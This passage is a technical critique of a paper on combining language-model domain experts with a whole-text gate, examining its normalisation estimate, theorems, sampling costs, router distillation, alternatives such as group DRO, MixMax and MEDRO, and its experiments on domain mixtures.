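### Estimating the normalisation sum

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Cortes and colleagues estimate the sum from the training batch B:

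$$\hat Z=\frac1{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\frac{\pi_g(x)}{q(x)},\qquad q(x)=\frac1p\sum_k\pi_k(x).$$

Here q is the equal-weight whole-text average. The texts in the batch come from the training data rather than from q. If they came from q, the estimate would be correct on average, and its variance would be modest because each ratio lies between 0 and p. With training texts, the estimate relies on the experts reproducing their domains almost perfectly, and a larger batch does not reduce the error when they don't.

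The earlier example with three domains and six texts shows the effect. Each domain has two equally likely texts, and its expert gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The best gate gives each of the six texts probability 1/6, so the true Z is 1. On training data, the ratios are 0.625 and 2.5, which average to an estimate of 1.56, so the multiplier would penalise a correctly normalised gate.

This error removes the main reason for having a gate. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so

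$$\frac1{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\log\frac{\pi_g(x)}{q(x)}\;\le\;\log\hat Z.$$

If the gate satisfies the estimated constraint, the right side is zero, and the gate's average loss on the balanced batch cannot be lower than that of the equal-weight average. The gate can still lower the loss in one domain by raising it in another, as different fixed weights would. In the example, the algorithm would settle on equal weights, with a loss of 1.32 nats per text in every domain, compared with 1.10 for the best gate.

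The reported behaviour of μ fits this analysis better than the paper's explanation. Cortes and colleagues write that μ rose steadily in the first epoch because the untrained gate had a Z of about 1/p. But a gate with roughly equal weights has a Z of about 1, and a Z below 1 would make μ fall. A rising μ means that the estimate of Z was above 1, as happens when the gate learns to pick the right expert for each training text and the estimate approaches p.

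An error in Z also shifts the reported loss. The properly normalised model is $\pi_g/Z$, so its loss is the reported loss plus log Z. If Z is 1.5, the reported loss is too low by 0.41 nats per text. Since Z cannot exceed p, it is too low by at most log p nats per text, which is also the limit on a gate's gain over equal weights.

A better estimate of Z requires texts sampled from the experts. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average ratio is unbiased when the samples come from the distribution in the denominator. With three experts, 1,000 such texts would give an estimate of Z with a standard error below 0.05.

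Even when an estimate of Z is unbiased, its logarithm is too low on average, which makes a model look better than it is. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, where they used a score for the whole text to correct a language model's probabilities. They added a second estimate of log Z that is too high on average for large samples, and used the two estimates as lower and upper bounds. For a gate with three experts and 1,000 samples, the bias would be only about 0.001 nats per text.

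### What the convergence theorems cover

Theorem 4.2 bounds the excess worst-case loss and the distance of Z from 1 for the three-player version. Both bounds are of order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, so quadrupling the number of steps halves them.

The proof requires the objective to be convex in what the gate player controls. The objective is convex in a table of weights but not in the parameters of a neural network, so the theorem does not cover the gate that Cortes and colleagues train. They acknowledge this and rely on the stable training they observed.

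The theorem also concerns the gate averaged over all steps, but the published training loop does not average it. In minimax games, the current strategies can keep circling the solution while their average converges. Averaging tables is easy, but averaging the outputs of neural gates would require storing many copies of the network. Finally, the proof assumes the correct value of Z, so with the batch estimate, even perfect convergence would solve a different problem.

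### Why the gate cannot write one token at a time

An ordinary language model computes the probability of the next token from the tokens before it. The gate's weights depend on the complete text, so the probability of the next token is

$$\pi_g(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})=\frac{\sum_{z}\pi_g(x_{<t},\,x_t,\,z)}{\sum_{y,z}\pi_g(x_{<t},\,y,\,z)},$$

where y runs over the possible next tokens and z over everything that could follow. Deng and colleagues derive a similar formula for their model. They generate 40 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,096, which gives about $10^{188}$ possible continuations.

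Sampling methods avoid these sums by generating complete texts first and correcting afterwards. They draw these texts from the equal-weight average q, which is easy to sample by choosing an expert at random and using it to generate the whole text.

*Importance resampling* draws N candidates, gives each the weight $\pi_g(x)/q(x)$ and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. If three candidates have weights of 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5, they are picked with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%. The result only approximates a sample from the gated model, but the approximation improves as N grows. Chan and colleagues note that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the distribution that supplies the candidates. For a normalised gate this divergence is at most log p, so the number of samples needed grows at worst roughly in proportion to p.

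*Rejection sampling* gives exact samples. It accepts a candidate with probability

$$\frac{\pi_g(x)}{p\,q(x)}=\frac{\sum_kg(x,k)\,\pi_k(x)}{\sum_k\pi_k(x)},$$

and otherwise draws another. The average acceptance rate is Z/p, or 1/p for a normalised gate. With 10 experts, the method needs 10 candidates on average. All 10 experts have to process each candidate, which makes 100 expert passes for one finished text. With 100 experts it takes 100 candidates and 10,000 passes. Cortes and colleagues describe the cost as linear in p, but it grows with p².

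The acceptance rate can also be used to check normalisation without extra computation. With three experts, a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.33 would mean that Z is 1.5 rather than 1. These rates apply to text generated without a prompt. After a prompt that clearly comes from one domain, the rate is roughly the gate's weight on that domain's expert.

Both methods correct a text only after it is complete. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) points out this weakness in importance sampling. Sequential Monte Carlo instead extends several partial texts at the same time and regularly replaces the unpromising ones with copies of better ones. A whole-text gate gives no weights for partial texts, so sequential Monte Carlo would need a second gate trained on partial texts.

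The potential benefit is larger for products of experts, where the candidates can be much further from the target. Chan and colleagues multiplied GPT-2's predictions for the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying token by token gave too much probability to vague endings such as "a great guy", while multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured "Carl Sagan".

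### Distilling the gate into a router

To avoid repeated sampling, Cortes and colleagues train a router that sees only earlier tokens, a step they call structural distillation. The experts stay unchanged, and the router's weights $\gamma_k(x_{<t})$ define the model

$$\pi_\gamma(x)=\prod_t\sum_k\gamma_k(x_{<t})\,\pi_k(x_t\,|\,x_{<t}).$$

The objective is to minimise $D(\pi_g\,\|\,\pi_\gamma)$. Since $\pi_g$ is fixed, this is the same as maximising the router's log-probability on texts sampled from the gated model, which is ordinary language-model training.

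Proposition F.1 describes the best router as one whose weights are the probabilities that the text comes from each expert, given the tokens so far. The formula in the proposition is different. It averages the gate's weight over possible completions:

$$\gamma_k^*(x_{<t})=\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_g}\big[g(x,k)\,\big|\,x_{<t}\big].$$

For the equal-weight average, g is always 1/p, so this formula gives every expert a weight of 1/p at every token. This per-token average loses 6.24 nats per text in the counting task instead of 0.69. Getting the true probability requires multiplying g(x,k) by $\pi_k(x)/\pi_g(x)$ inside the average. For a fixed whole-text average, the corrected formula reduces to Bayes' rule.

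Even the corrected router cannot always reproduce the gate. The proof assumes that, once the expert and the earlier tokens are known, the next token follows that expert's predictions. This assumption fails when the gate's weight depends on later tokens. Suppose each of the six texts in the earlier example is a single token. The gate can give each text a probability of 1/6. A router's weights cannot depend on the token being predicted, so the best weights are 1/3 for each expert, which give each text a probability of either 0.267 or 0.067. The divergence from the gated model is 0.22 nats per text, the same as the gate's advantage over equal weights in the earlier example.

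Theorem F.2 splits the total distillation error into errors at each token:

$$D(\pi_g\,\|\,\pi_\gamma)=\sum_t\mathbb E_{x_{<t}\sim\pi_g}\,D\big(\pi_g(\cdot|x_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\gamma(\cdot|x_{<t})\big).$$

This equality is correct. The theorem then bounds the error at each token by the divergence between the best router's weights and the trained router's. Cortes and colleagues conclude from this bound that there is no irreducible mismatch. The bound relies on Proposition F.1. In the single-token example, the two sets of weights are identical, so the bound is zero, but the error is 0.22 nats.

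Bayes' rule gives a router that reproduces the equal-weight average exactly. A normalised gate diverges from that average by at most log p, so the best router is within log p nats per text of the gated model. A poorly trained router can lose more. If the right weights are 0.99 and 0.01 but the router gives 0.95 and 0.05, the bound on the weights allows a loss of up to 0.025 nats per token, or 3.2 nats over 128 tokens.

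The training procedure itself does not depend on the proposition, and stored probabilities make it efficient:

1. Sample a set of texts from the gated model by rejection sampling or importance resampling.
2. For every token of these texts, store the probability that each expert gave it.
3. Train the router to minimise $-\log\sum_k\gamma_k(x_{<t})\,\pi_k(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})$, using the stored values.

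If the stored probabilities for a token are 0.02, 0.60 and 0.10 and the router's weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the mixture gives the token a probability of 0.384, a loss of 0.96 nats. Training doesn't run the experts again, because rejection sampling has already computed the stored probabilities. Collecting the texts can still take a lot of compute. With 100 experts, collecting 5,000 texts, the number used in the paper's counting experiment, would take about 500,000 candidates and 50 million expert passes.

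Cortes and colleagues argue that a fairly small set of texts is enough to train the gate, citing their generalisation bound for gates (Theorem 3.5). The bound contains a factor $C e^{M}$, where M is the largest loss per text under any expert and C is close to the highest probability that an expert gives any text. If losses range from 300 to 900 nats per text, the factor is around $e^{600}$, so the bound is useless. The theorem therefore does not show that a small router needs little data, though that may well be true.

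A gate that gives every expert a minimum weight allows a better bound. Only the loss relative to the equal-weight average depends on the gate, and with a minimum weight of 1%, the corresponding factor for that loss is at most 100.

### Running costs

With the distilled router, the computation per token is still proportional to p, although Cortes and colleagues claim "O(1)" generation, meaning that the computation does not grow with the number of experts. The router's formula adds up the predictions of all the experts at every token, and its softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every expert has to run. The router does remove the repeated candidates, since the system writes each text only once. In the paper's largest experiment, three experts of 1.6 billion parameters each process every token, so the computation is about the same as for the 4.9-billion-parameter single model in the comparison.

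The system can often generate text with less computation without changing the router's distribution. For each token, it can pick one expert at random according to the router's weights and sample from that expert alone. An expert that has been idle must first process the tokens it missed, but it can do so in parallel, and an expert that is never picked requires no computation. This works because the learned router takes only the tokens as input, whereas Bayes' rule requires every expert's probability for each token. Computing the loss of a text, or finding its most probable next token, still requires running all the experts.

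Generating text from the equal-weight whole-text average takes even less computation. Without a prompt, the system picks one expert at random to generate the whole text. With a prompt, every expert processes the prompt once, and the system picks one to generate the entire answer. Each expert's chance of being picked is proportional to the probability that expert assigned to the prompt.

The table counts expert passes for one text written from scratch.

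| Method | 10 experts | 100 experts | Samples from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 100 | 10,000 | Gated model, exactly |
| Importance resampling, 20 candidates | 200 | 2,000 | Gated model, approximately |
| Router, all experts at each token | 10 | 100 | Router's model |
| Router, one sampled expert at each token | 1 to 10 | 1 to 100 | Router's model |
| Equal-weight average, one expert per text | 1 | 1 | Equal-weight average |

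For a normalised gate, the 10,000 passes of rejection sampling improve on the last row by at most log 100, or 4.6 nats per text. That is 0.036 nats per token over 128 tokens, which would rarely justify the computation.

Cortes and colleagues also describe distillation, which trains a single new model on texts sampled from the gated model. The compute needed to run this new model does not depend on p, and the operator no longer has to keep the experts in memory. But changing one expert then requires sampling new texts and retraining the whole model.

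## Training one model for its weakest domain

An operator who wants one network instead of several can train a single model on data from all domains, with the goal of making its performance on its worst domain as good as possible. The main choice is how much each domain counts in training. These proportions, the *training shares*, can differ from the domain shares of the test data.

### Group DRO

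*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, trains a model to minimise its loss on the worst of several groups of data, here the worst domain. If $R_k(\theta)$ is the average loss on domain k of a model with parameters θ, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\lambda\;\sum_k\lambda_kR_k(\theta).$$

The inner maximum puts all the weight on one domain, but in practice the algorithm shifts the weights gradually. Each training step has three parts:

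1. Estimate the loss on every domain from a small batch of texts.
2. Multiply each domain's share by an exponential function of its loss, and rescale the shares to sum to one.
3. Change θ to reduce the loss weighted by the new shares.

Training one model for its weakest domain uses the same game as training the gate, except that the parameters being trained are the model's own. The convergence guarantee has the same gap for neural networks. No normalisation penalty is needed, because an ordinary language model's probabilities already sum to one. As with the gate, raw losses would push the shares towards whichever domain is hardest to predict, so the operator should first subtract a good expert's loss on each domain from the model's loss.

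Oren and colleagues applied this kind of training to language models in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019). They started from *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of the data. CVaR can be too cautious when applied to single sentences. If nine sentences have a loss of 20 nats each and a garbled one has a loss of 60, then at α = 0.1 only the garbled sentence counts. The model would learn to predict invalid sentences at the expense of valid ones. Their alternative, topic CVaR, guards against high loss on topics instead of on arbitrary collections of sentences.

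Sagawa, Koh and colleagues then developed group DRO for neural networks with groups known in advance. In 2023, Xie and colleagues used a similar game in DoReMi to find what share of a language model's training data should come from each domain.

The evidence that group DRO beats simpler methods is weak. Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, describe existing methods as expensive and unstable, and cite work by Idrissi and colleagues in which training on balanced groups sometimes gave a better worst case. *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Jeong, Kahng and Kim, 2025) reports similar results. Across eight image and text classification datasets, average worst-group accuracy was 57.6% for ordinary training, 67.4% for group DRO and 68.7% for reweighting the data to balance the groups. Classification results are only indirect evidence about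 language models, but balanced training is a baseline that any more elaborate method should have to beat.

### MixMax

MixMax finds the training shares before training the final model. Thudi and Maddison assume a model flexible enough to copy any distribution. Trained on the mixture $P_\lambda$, such a model becomes $P_\lambda$, and its average loss on that mixture is the entropy $H(P_\lambda)$. Their minimax theorem then reduces the worst-case problem for whole texts to

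$$\max_\lambda\;H(P_\lambda),\qquad H(P_\lambda)=-\sum_xP_\lambda(x)\log P_\lambda(x).$$

Entropy is a concave function of the shares, so small uphill steps lead to the global maximum. At the maximum, every domain with a positive share has the same loss, and no other domain has a higher loss. A model trained on data mixed in these shares therefore has the smallest possible worst-case raw loss.

In practice nobody knows the true distributions, so the algorithm uses trained substitutes:

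1. Train a small proxy model on each domain.
2. Average the proxies' probabilities, using the current shares as weights.
3. Compute the loss of this average on texts from every domain, weighted by the same shares.
4. Change the shares by exponentiated gradient to increase the loss, and repeat from step 2.

The operator can then train a new model on the final shares or keep the weighted average of the proxies. Training the proxies takes about as much computation as training one model on all the data. When the task is to predict an answer from a prompt, the average in step 2 becomes the distribution-weighted rule. When the experts are exact, MixMax can therefore find that rule's starting weights by concave maximisation, whereas Hoffman and colleagues had to solve a non-convex problem.

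A small example with two texts, *a* and *b*, shows what MixMax optimises. The first domain produces *a* 90% of the time and the second produces it 60% of the time. The table gives the results for a flexible model, in nats per text.

| Training shares | Loss, domain 1 | Loss, domain 2 | KL divergence, domain 1 | KL divergence, domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
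| 0, 1 (MixMax) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.54, 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

MixMax gives the second domain the whole share because that domain is less predictable. This achieves the lowest worst-case raw loss, 0.67, but more than triples the divergence on the first domain. The shares in the last row minimise the largest divergence.

The difference is far greater for long texts. If two domains share no texts, the entropy is highest when each domain's share is proportional to $e^{H_k}$, where $H_k$ is its own entropy. With the earlier unavoidable losses of 200 nats per text for code and 450 for web pages, code would get a share of about $e^{-250}$, so in practice the final model would be trained on no code. MixMax with raw loss would therefore fail on large generative models, although Thudi and Maddison write that it can immediately scale to them.

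Subtracting each domain's entropy from its loss fixes the problem. The objective then becomes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and its maximum is the unavoidable loss given by the redundancy-capacity theorem. When domains share no texts, equal shares of the training data are best. Unequal shares help when some domains overlap. Suppose the three domains are two copies of one encyclopedia and a collection of code. With equal shares, a flexible model's divergence on code is log 3, or 1.10 nats per text. Giving code half the data lowers the worst case to log 2, or 0.69.

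Concavity can also fail when proxies replace the true distributions. Suppose two domains are identical, each with two equally likely texts. One proxy is exact, and the other assigns the texts probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The loss of the proxies' weighted average is convex in the shares, and the algorithm moves all the weight to the worse proxy, whose loss is 0.92 nats rather than 0.69. Training a new model on those shares would do no harm, since both domains have the same data, but keeping the weighted average of the proxies as the final model would result in the higher loss.

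### How MixMax performed

Thudi and Maddison tested MixMax on sequences of up to ten tokens from a vocabulary of four. The domains were three random Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before. They varied how similar the chains were and gave each method 800 training sequences per length from each chain.

They compared training shares by the worst-domain loss of a perfect model of each mixture. MixMax's shares always did better than DoReMi's, group DRO's and equal shares, and their lead grew as the chains became less alike. Group DRO's shares did about as well as equal shares. Group DRO is meant to supply a trained model rather than shares, so they also compared its model with the weighted average of MixMax's proxies. The average had a lower worst-case loss with a similar amount of training.

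These results come from the developers of one of the competing methods, who picked each method's settings by its loss on the test set. The sequences are also too short to show the problem with raw loss, because the chains' entropies cannot differ by hundreds of nats.

Their other experiments used XGBoost, a decision-tree method, to predict income from census records and a label from annotations of celebrity photographs. MixMax matched or beat balanced training in all twelve settings. They highlight the gains in three settings, where worst-group accuracy rose by 1.6, 2.3 and 3.2 percentage points. MixMax helped most when balanced training was furthest behind separate models for each group.

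Training shares matter in practice mostly for reasons that a comparison of perfect models leaves out. The limit for a whole-text average of perfect experts also holds for a flexible model trained on the same shares, so even a 2% share adds at most 0.03 nats per token over 128 tokens. A much larger effect from changing the shares must come from limited data, limited capacity or unfinished training. Thudi and Maddison note that it is unclear whether DoReMi's benefits come from faster convergence or from a better final model. For long texts from distinct domains, this limit makes faster convergence the more plausible explanation. They also mention a later data-mixing method by Fan and colleagues that abandoned the worst-case objective. With enough computation, DoReMi performed about as well as that method.

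### The adversary's shares as training data

The game that trains the gate also produces the domain shares on which the best gate has its highest loss. Cortes and colleagues call these shares the *least favourable mixture*. They propose training a single model on them when an operator lacks the resources to run several experts, as a principled replacement for equal shares or shares based on dataset size.

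MixMax looks for the mixture that is hardest for a flexible new model, while the gate's adversary looks for the one that is hardest for a particular set of experts. These mixtures can be very different because a new model does not inherit the experts' mistakes.

For example, suppose one domain consists of the single text *c*, and its expert is perfect. The other has two equally likely texts, *a* and *b*, but its expert gives them probabilities of 0.9994 and 0.0006, an error of 3 nats. No gate can give *b* a probability above 0.0006. The best gate therefore lowers the probability of *c* to about 0.05, and the loss on each domain is then 3.02 nats. The least favourable shares are 2.5% for the first domain and 97.5% for the second.

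A flexible single model trained on the proposed shares would have a divergence of 3.69 nats on the first domain. With equal shares, its divergence would be 0.69 nats on both domains. The proposed shares make the worst-case divergence more than five times as large because they compensate for a weakness that the new model does not have.

The shares would be more useful if the domains that were hard for the experts were also hard for the new model, as they might be if both had the same architecture and too little data. Even then, if the experts had errors of hundreds of nats per text, the adversary would put nearly all the weight on one domain. In the counting task, the adversary settled on equal shares, which Cortes and colleagues had also used to train their ordinary single model. That experiment therefore cannot show whether the least favourable shares are better than balanced training.

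### Several heads on a shared network

A network can also share most of its parameters between domains and keep a small part separate for each. Jeong and colleagues' method, MEDRO, has one shared network that extracts features from the input and m classifier heads, one for each training domain. It applies every head to every domain. If $R_{i,j}$ is the loss of head i on domain j, the objective is

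$$\min_\theta\Big[\sum_iR_{i,i}(\theta)+\gamma\,\max_{i,j}R_{i,j}(\theta)\Big].$$

The sum keeps each head good at its own domain, and the maximum penalises the worst pairing of any head with any domain. With three domains there are nine pairings. The number γ balances the two goals. At test time, the system either averages the heads' raw scores or weights them with a small gate.

Jeong and colleagues justify the mismatched pairings by noting that a head may receive inputs from the wrong domain. Cross-entropy loss provides a more concrete reason, because averaging raw scores amounts to a product of experts with equal powers, whose loss on a domain is at most the average of the heads' losses there. Keeping every $R_{i,j}$ low therefore limits the averaged system's loss on every domain. If each head had low loss only on its own domain, this bound would not guarantee a low loss for the averaged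 system.

Jeong and colleagues first tested MEDRO on two image tasks in which a misleading cue usually predicts the answer. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. In Waterbirds, only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

| Training | CelebA average | CelebA worst group | Waterbirds average | Waterbirds worst group |
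|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.9% | 39.2% | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.7% | 96.1% | 84.1% |
| MEDRO | 92.2% | 89.4% | 94.2% | 86.3% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from group DRO. MEDRO's further gain is fairly clear on CelebA but not on Waterbirds, where it is about the size of the variation between runs. Jeong and colleagues also chose γ using results on the same two datasets.

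On the benchmark of eight datasets, MEDRO averaged 69.5% on the worst group and 70.0% with a gate. Ordinary group DRO averaged 67.4%, and a version with as many heads as MEDRO averaged 67.8%, so the extra heads explain little of MEDRO's improvement. The objective seems to matter more. However, two datasets account for nearly two-thirds of the improvement over ordinary group DRO, and MEDRO beats simple reweighting by less than one point without the gate and by 1.3 points with it. On this benchmark, the researchers could also use group labels to choose settings, which they acknowledge is not feasible in deployment.

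MEDRO's largest apparent gain was on hospital images from outside the training domains, where it scored 87.8%, compared with 68.4% for group DRO. But MEDRO started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same pretraining raised the score of ordinary training from 70.8% to 84.2%, so MEDRO's objective may have added only three or four points.

The method would need changes to work for language modelling. A code head has a very high loss on prose, so the mismatched pairings would dominate the maximum, and training would push every head towards being a generalist.

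### Do domains interfere with each other?

Cortes and colleagues argue that separate experts should beat a single model because it has to compromise between domains. Their theoretical argument relies on the Jensen-Shannon limit, which applies equally to a gated combination.

The simplest test has two equally common domains that share no texts, a perfect expert for each, and a flexible single model. The largest expert error is 0 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the domains is 0.69 nats, so the condition under which Cortes and colleagues guarantee that the gate beats the single model holds. But the single model learns the equal mixture of the domains, as does an equal-weight average of the experts. Both have a divergence of 0 from the mixture and 0.69 on each domain. No gate can improve on either figure, so despite the guarantee, the gate can at best match the single model.

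They also claim that for distinct domains the gate's worst-case loss falls to the largest expert error, which here is 0. Their upper bound on the gate's loss includes a log p term, from which they subtract a "diversity gain". The gain cancels the term completely only when the test data are evenly mixed. The worst case occurs when all the test data come from one domain, where the gain is zero and so the log p term remains.

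#### Theorem D.1

Theorem D.1 is meant to measure how much a single model loses by training on everything. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the lowest divergence on domain k that any model in a given family can reach, and let $\hat\pi_\lambda$ be the family's best model for the mixture. Then

$$D(P_\lambda\,\|\,\hat\pi_\lambda)\;\ge\;\sum_k\lambda_k\varepsilon_k-\mathrm{JSD}_\lambda.$$

The inequality is correct but can be uninformative. For two equally common domains with no shared texts and errors of 0.1, the right side is 0.1 − 0.69 = −0.59, a bound that every KL divergence satisfies because none is negative.

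With errors of several hundred nats per text, the lower bound for the single model is positive, but it still does not show that the experts do better. A fixed average of the experts, weighted by domain share, has a divergence of at most $\sum_k\lambda_k\varepsilon_k$ from the mixture. The single model's lower bound is smaller than this upper bound by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so either system could do better.

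The proof assumes only that the single model cannot beat the family's best specialist on that specialist's own domain. This holds by definition if both come from the same family. Cortes and colleagues suggest that one can also assume it for the actual experts, but that assumes much of what the comparison is meant to establish. A larger single model might beat a small encyclopedia expert on encyclopedia text, especially if it learns some of the same facts from educational web pages.

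The paper also draws opposite conclusions from the same formula. In one passage, it claims that a single model necessarily gets worse as the domains become less alike, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence rises. In another, it claims that the model's guaranteed error grows as the domains overlap more, because the divergence falls and the bound in Theorem D.1 rises. The problem with the second reading is clear when two domains are identical. The bound is then at its highest for given errors, even though a single model faces no conflict between the domains.

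#### Theorem 3.4

Theorem 3.4 concerns what Cortes and colleagues call linear model families. It states that the best single model for a mixture is exactly the mixture of the best models for the separate domains:

$$\pi^*(P_\lambda)=\sum_k\lambda_k\,\pi^*(P_k).$$

They conclude that using experts is safe, since in such settings it loses nothing compared with retraining.

They count exponential families as linear, and the normal distributions with variance 1 are a standard example of an exponential family. Suppose two equally common domains are normal distributions in this family, with means −3 and 3. The best model in the family for each domain matches it exactly. The best single model for the mixture must have the same mean as the mixture, so it is the normal distribution centred on 0. But the average of the two experts has two peaks, at −3 and 3. The two sides of the equation are therefore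 different distributions, and the theorem is false for this family.

The single normal distribution has a divergence of 4.5 nats on each domain and 3.81 nats from the mixture, while the averaged experts have a divergence of 0 from the mixture. The experts do better in this counterexample, which refutes the theorem that they and the single model coincide.

The error in the proof is the assumption that a weighted average of models belongs to the same family as the models. This holds for the family of all distributions over a finite set of texts, but a model from that family can copy its training data exactly, and the theorem then reduces to the fact that a mixture is the average of its parts. The average of two transformers is generally not a transformer of the same size, so the theorem does not cover language models.

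#### Limited capacity

The normal distributions show one way domains can compete. A model with a single peak cannot fit two distant groups of data, however long it trains. The experts do better because together they have two peaks. A single model with two peaks would match them exactly.

A fair comparison therefore has to give the single model and the combined experts similar resources, and it is unclear which of them limited capacity then favours. With separate experts, training on one domain doesn't change the parameters used for another. But the encyclopedia expert and the web expert both have to learn English grammar and many of the same facts, which a single model can store once. A single model can also use more of its capacity for a difficult domain, while experts of equal size give every domain the same amount.

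#### Conflicting gradients

A single model may also fail to find a good solution that its architecture allows, because training on one domain undoes progress on another. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the losses on two domains. If the training shares are $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the step size is η, one step changes the first domain's loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\big(w_1\,\|g_1\|^2+w_2\,g_1\!\cdot g_2\big).$$

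The first domain's loss rises when the two domains' gradients point in sufficiently different directions and the second gradient is large enough. For example, if the gradients have lengths 1 and 3 and their dot product is −1.5, equal shares raise the first domain's loss by 0.25η and lower the second's by 3.75η. Shares of 0.75 and 0.25 lower both losses, by 0.375η and 1.125η. If the first domain is the weaker one, group DRO increases its share.

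No choice of shares can help both domains when their gradients are exactly opposed. Cortes and colleagues say this holds throughout their counting task, where one domain counts up and the other counts down. However, an untrained model gives each of the 100 tokens the same probability, and the two gradients with respect to the next-token scores are then almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01. They are exactly opposed once the model gives probability 1/2 to each of the two neighbouring numbers, which is the best possible prediction at the second token of an evenly mixed test. Once the direction is clear, the two domains no longer require different answers to the same input.

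Cortes and colleagues also treat the shape of a loss curve as evidence of interference. When they trained a new single model for each test mixture, the loss was highest near equal shares. But the lowest possible loss has the same shape. In the counting task, this minimum is log 100, or 4.61 nats per text, when all texts count in one direction, and 5.30 nats when the two directions are equally common. Even a perfect model would therefore produce such a curve, and only loss above the minimum could be due to interference.

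Domains can still conflict when the inputs reveal the domain, because the model uses the same parameters for different inputs. Cortes and colleagues give translation from English into French and into German as an example. Even if the prompt names the target language, an update that improves the French could make the German worse. A researcher can check for this by computing a separate gradient for each domain during training and recording the dot products between them. Persistently negative values in the shared layers would be much better evidence of interference than the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which depends only on the data and is the same for every model.

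## What experiments show when the mix of domains changes

Cortes and colleagues trained their gate once and then tested it on several mixes of domains, first on the counting task and then on real text. The combined experts had a lower loss than a single model in nearly every comparison, but the experiments don't show whether the gate contributed much to that.

### The counting task

This task uses one-layer transformers with only a few thousand parameters. Cortes and colleagues trained one expert on about 51,000 texts that count up and another on the same number of texts that count down. They trained the single models on an equal mix of both sets. The smaller single model has roughly as many parameters as the two experts together, and the larger one has about a fifth more than the experts and the gate combined. The test data ranged from only texts that count down to only texts that count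 up, in steps of ten percentage points.

The gate had a lower loss than both single models on every mix, including the two where all the texts came from one domain, so its worst-case loss in this task was also lower. The results, averaged over five runs, appear only as curves, so the size of the gap is hard to state.

The researchers also trained a new single model for each test mix, using the same domain shares. The gate still did better when each domain had at least 30% of the texts. The single models did better when nearly all the texts came from one domain. They are then larger specialists, with 16 or 20 numbers per token embedding instead of an expert's 8. An operator who doesn't know the mix in advance could not use them, so the equal-share models are the relevant comparison.

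The reason the equal-share models did worse is less clear. Cortes and colleagues attribute this to the contradiction between the two rules, but the contradiction affects only the second token. From the third token on, the next number in both domains is whichever neighbour of the latest number did not come just before it. Even a one-layer transformer can in principle apply this rule by looking back one position. The single models may have had too little training to learn it. If they used the stated batch size of 64 and 800 steps, they saw about 25,600 texts from each domain, half as many as that domain's expert.

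Part of the gate's lead could also come from the way its loss is computed. On an equal mix, no properly normalised model can average less than 0.53 nats per token, but a gate that reads the whole text and gives the right expert all the weight would score 0.46. The distilled router is a useful check because its probabilities always sum to one. It performed almost as well as the gate and clearly better than the larger equal-share model, which has about as many parameters as the router system. Most of the gate's lead over these single models is therefore probably real.

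In two further tests, the researchers replaced 50% or 75% of the upward domain with downward texts. The gate again had the lowest loss on most mixes, and the exact-share models did better only when nearly all the test data came from the pure downward domain. These results fit the interference explanation poorly, because the only expert trained on upward texts now has to learn both rules, as the single model does, but in a smaller network. Keeping the rules in separate networks could then help only with the downward texts.

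### Wikipedia, code and web text

For the first test on real text, Cortes and colleagues trained each of the three experts on 80,000 texts of 128 tokens and tested all systems on 20,000 held-out texts. They compared the gate with a single model and with a mixture-of-experts network. The mixture-of-experts network is trained from scratch as one network on an equal mix, and it has shared attention layers and a router that distributes tokens among three feed-forward blocks. In a second test, they used experts of 1.6 billion parameters and a gate of 2.5 million parameters.

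| System | Total parameters | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with gate | 20 million | 4.994 | 148 |
| Mixture-of-experts network | 20 million | 5.080 | 161 |
| Single model | 19.8 million | 5.133 | 170 |
| Experts with gate | 4.9 billion | 4.734 | 114 |
| Single model | 4.9 billion | 4.829 | 125 |

The differences are much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.006 to 0.013 nats per token. But all the losses are very high. The lowest perplexity in the table is 114, whereas Li and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter experts reached 13.0 on their eight domains, and different data can hardly explain so large a gap. Making the experts almost 250 times larger lowered the gated system's loss by only 0.26 nats per token, which also suggests that the large models had very little training or very little data. The small experts were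 trained on about 10 million tokens each, but the description of the larger test does not include a token count.

The tests compare systems at an early stage of learning. A model that trains on one domain may improve faster at first, and the lead could shrink or disappear with more training. The lead is 0.095 nats per token in the larger test and 0.139 in the smaller one, but two tests are too few to establish a trend.

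The stated sizes of the small models are also inconsistent. Each expert is listed with 6.5 million parameters and an embedding dimension of 256. But the experts use GPT-2's tokenizer, which has 50,257 tokens, so the input embeddings alone would need 12.9 million parameters at that dimension. The single model's stated dimension of 184 does fit its stated size if it has separate input and output embeddings. Counted the same way, three experts of dimension 256 would have about 82 million parameters, four times as many as the single model. Either the experts' dimension is a misprint or the models compared were far from equal in size. The sizes in the larger test are consistent, so that test is safer to cite.

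### Changing the shares

Cortes and colleagues then tested the small systems on six unequal mixes. The last column here is the single model's loss minus the gate's.

| Shares (Wikipedia, code, web) | Single model | Gate | Gate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
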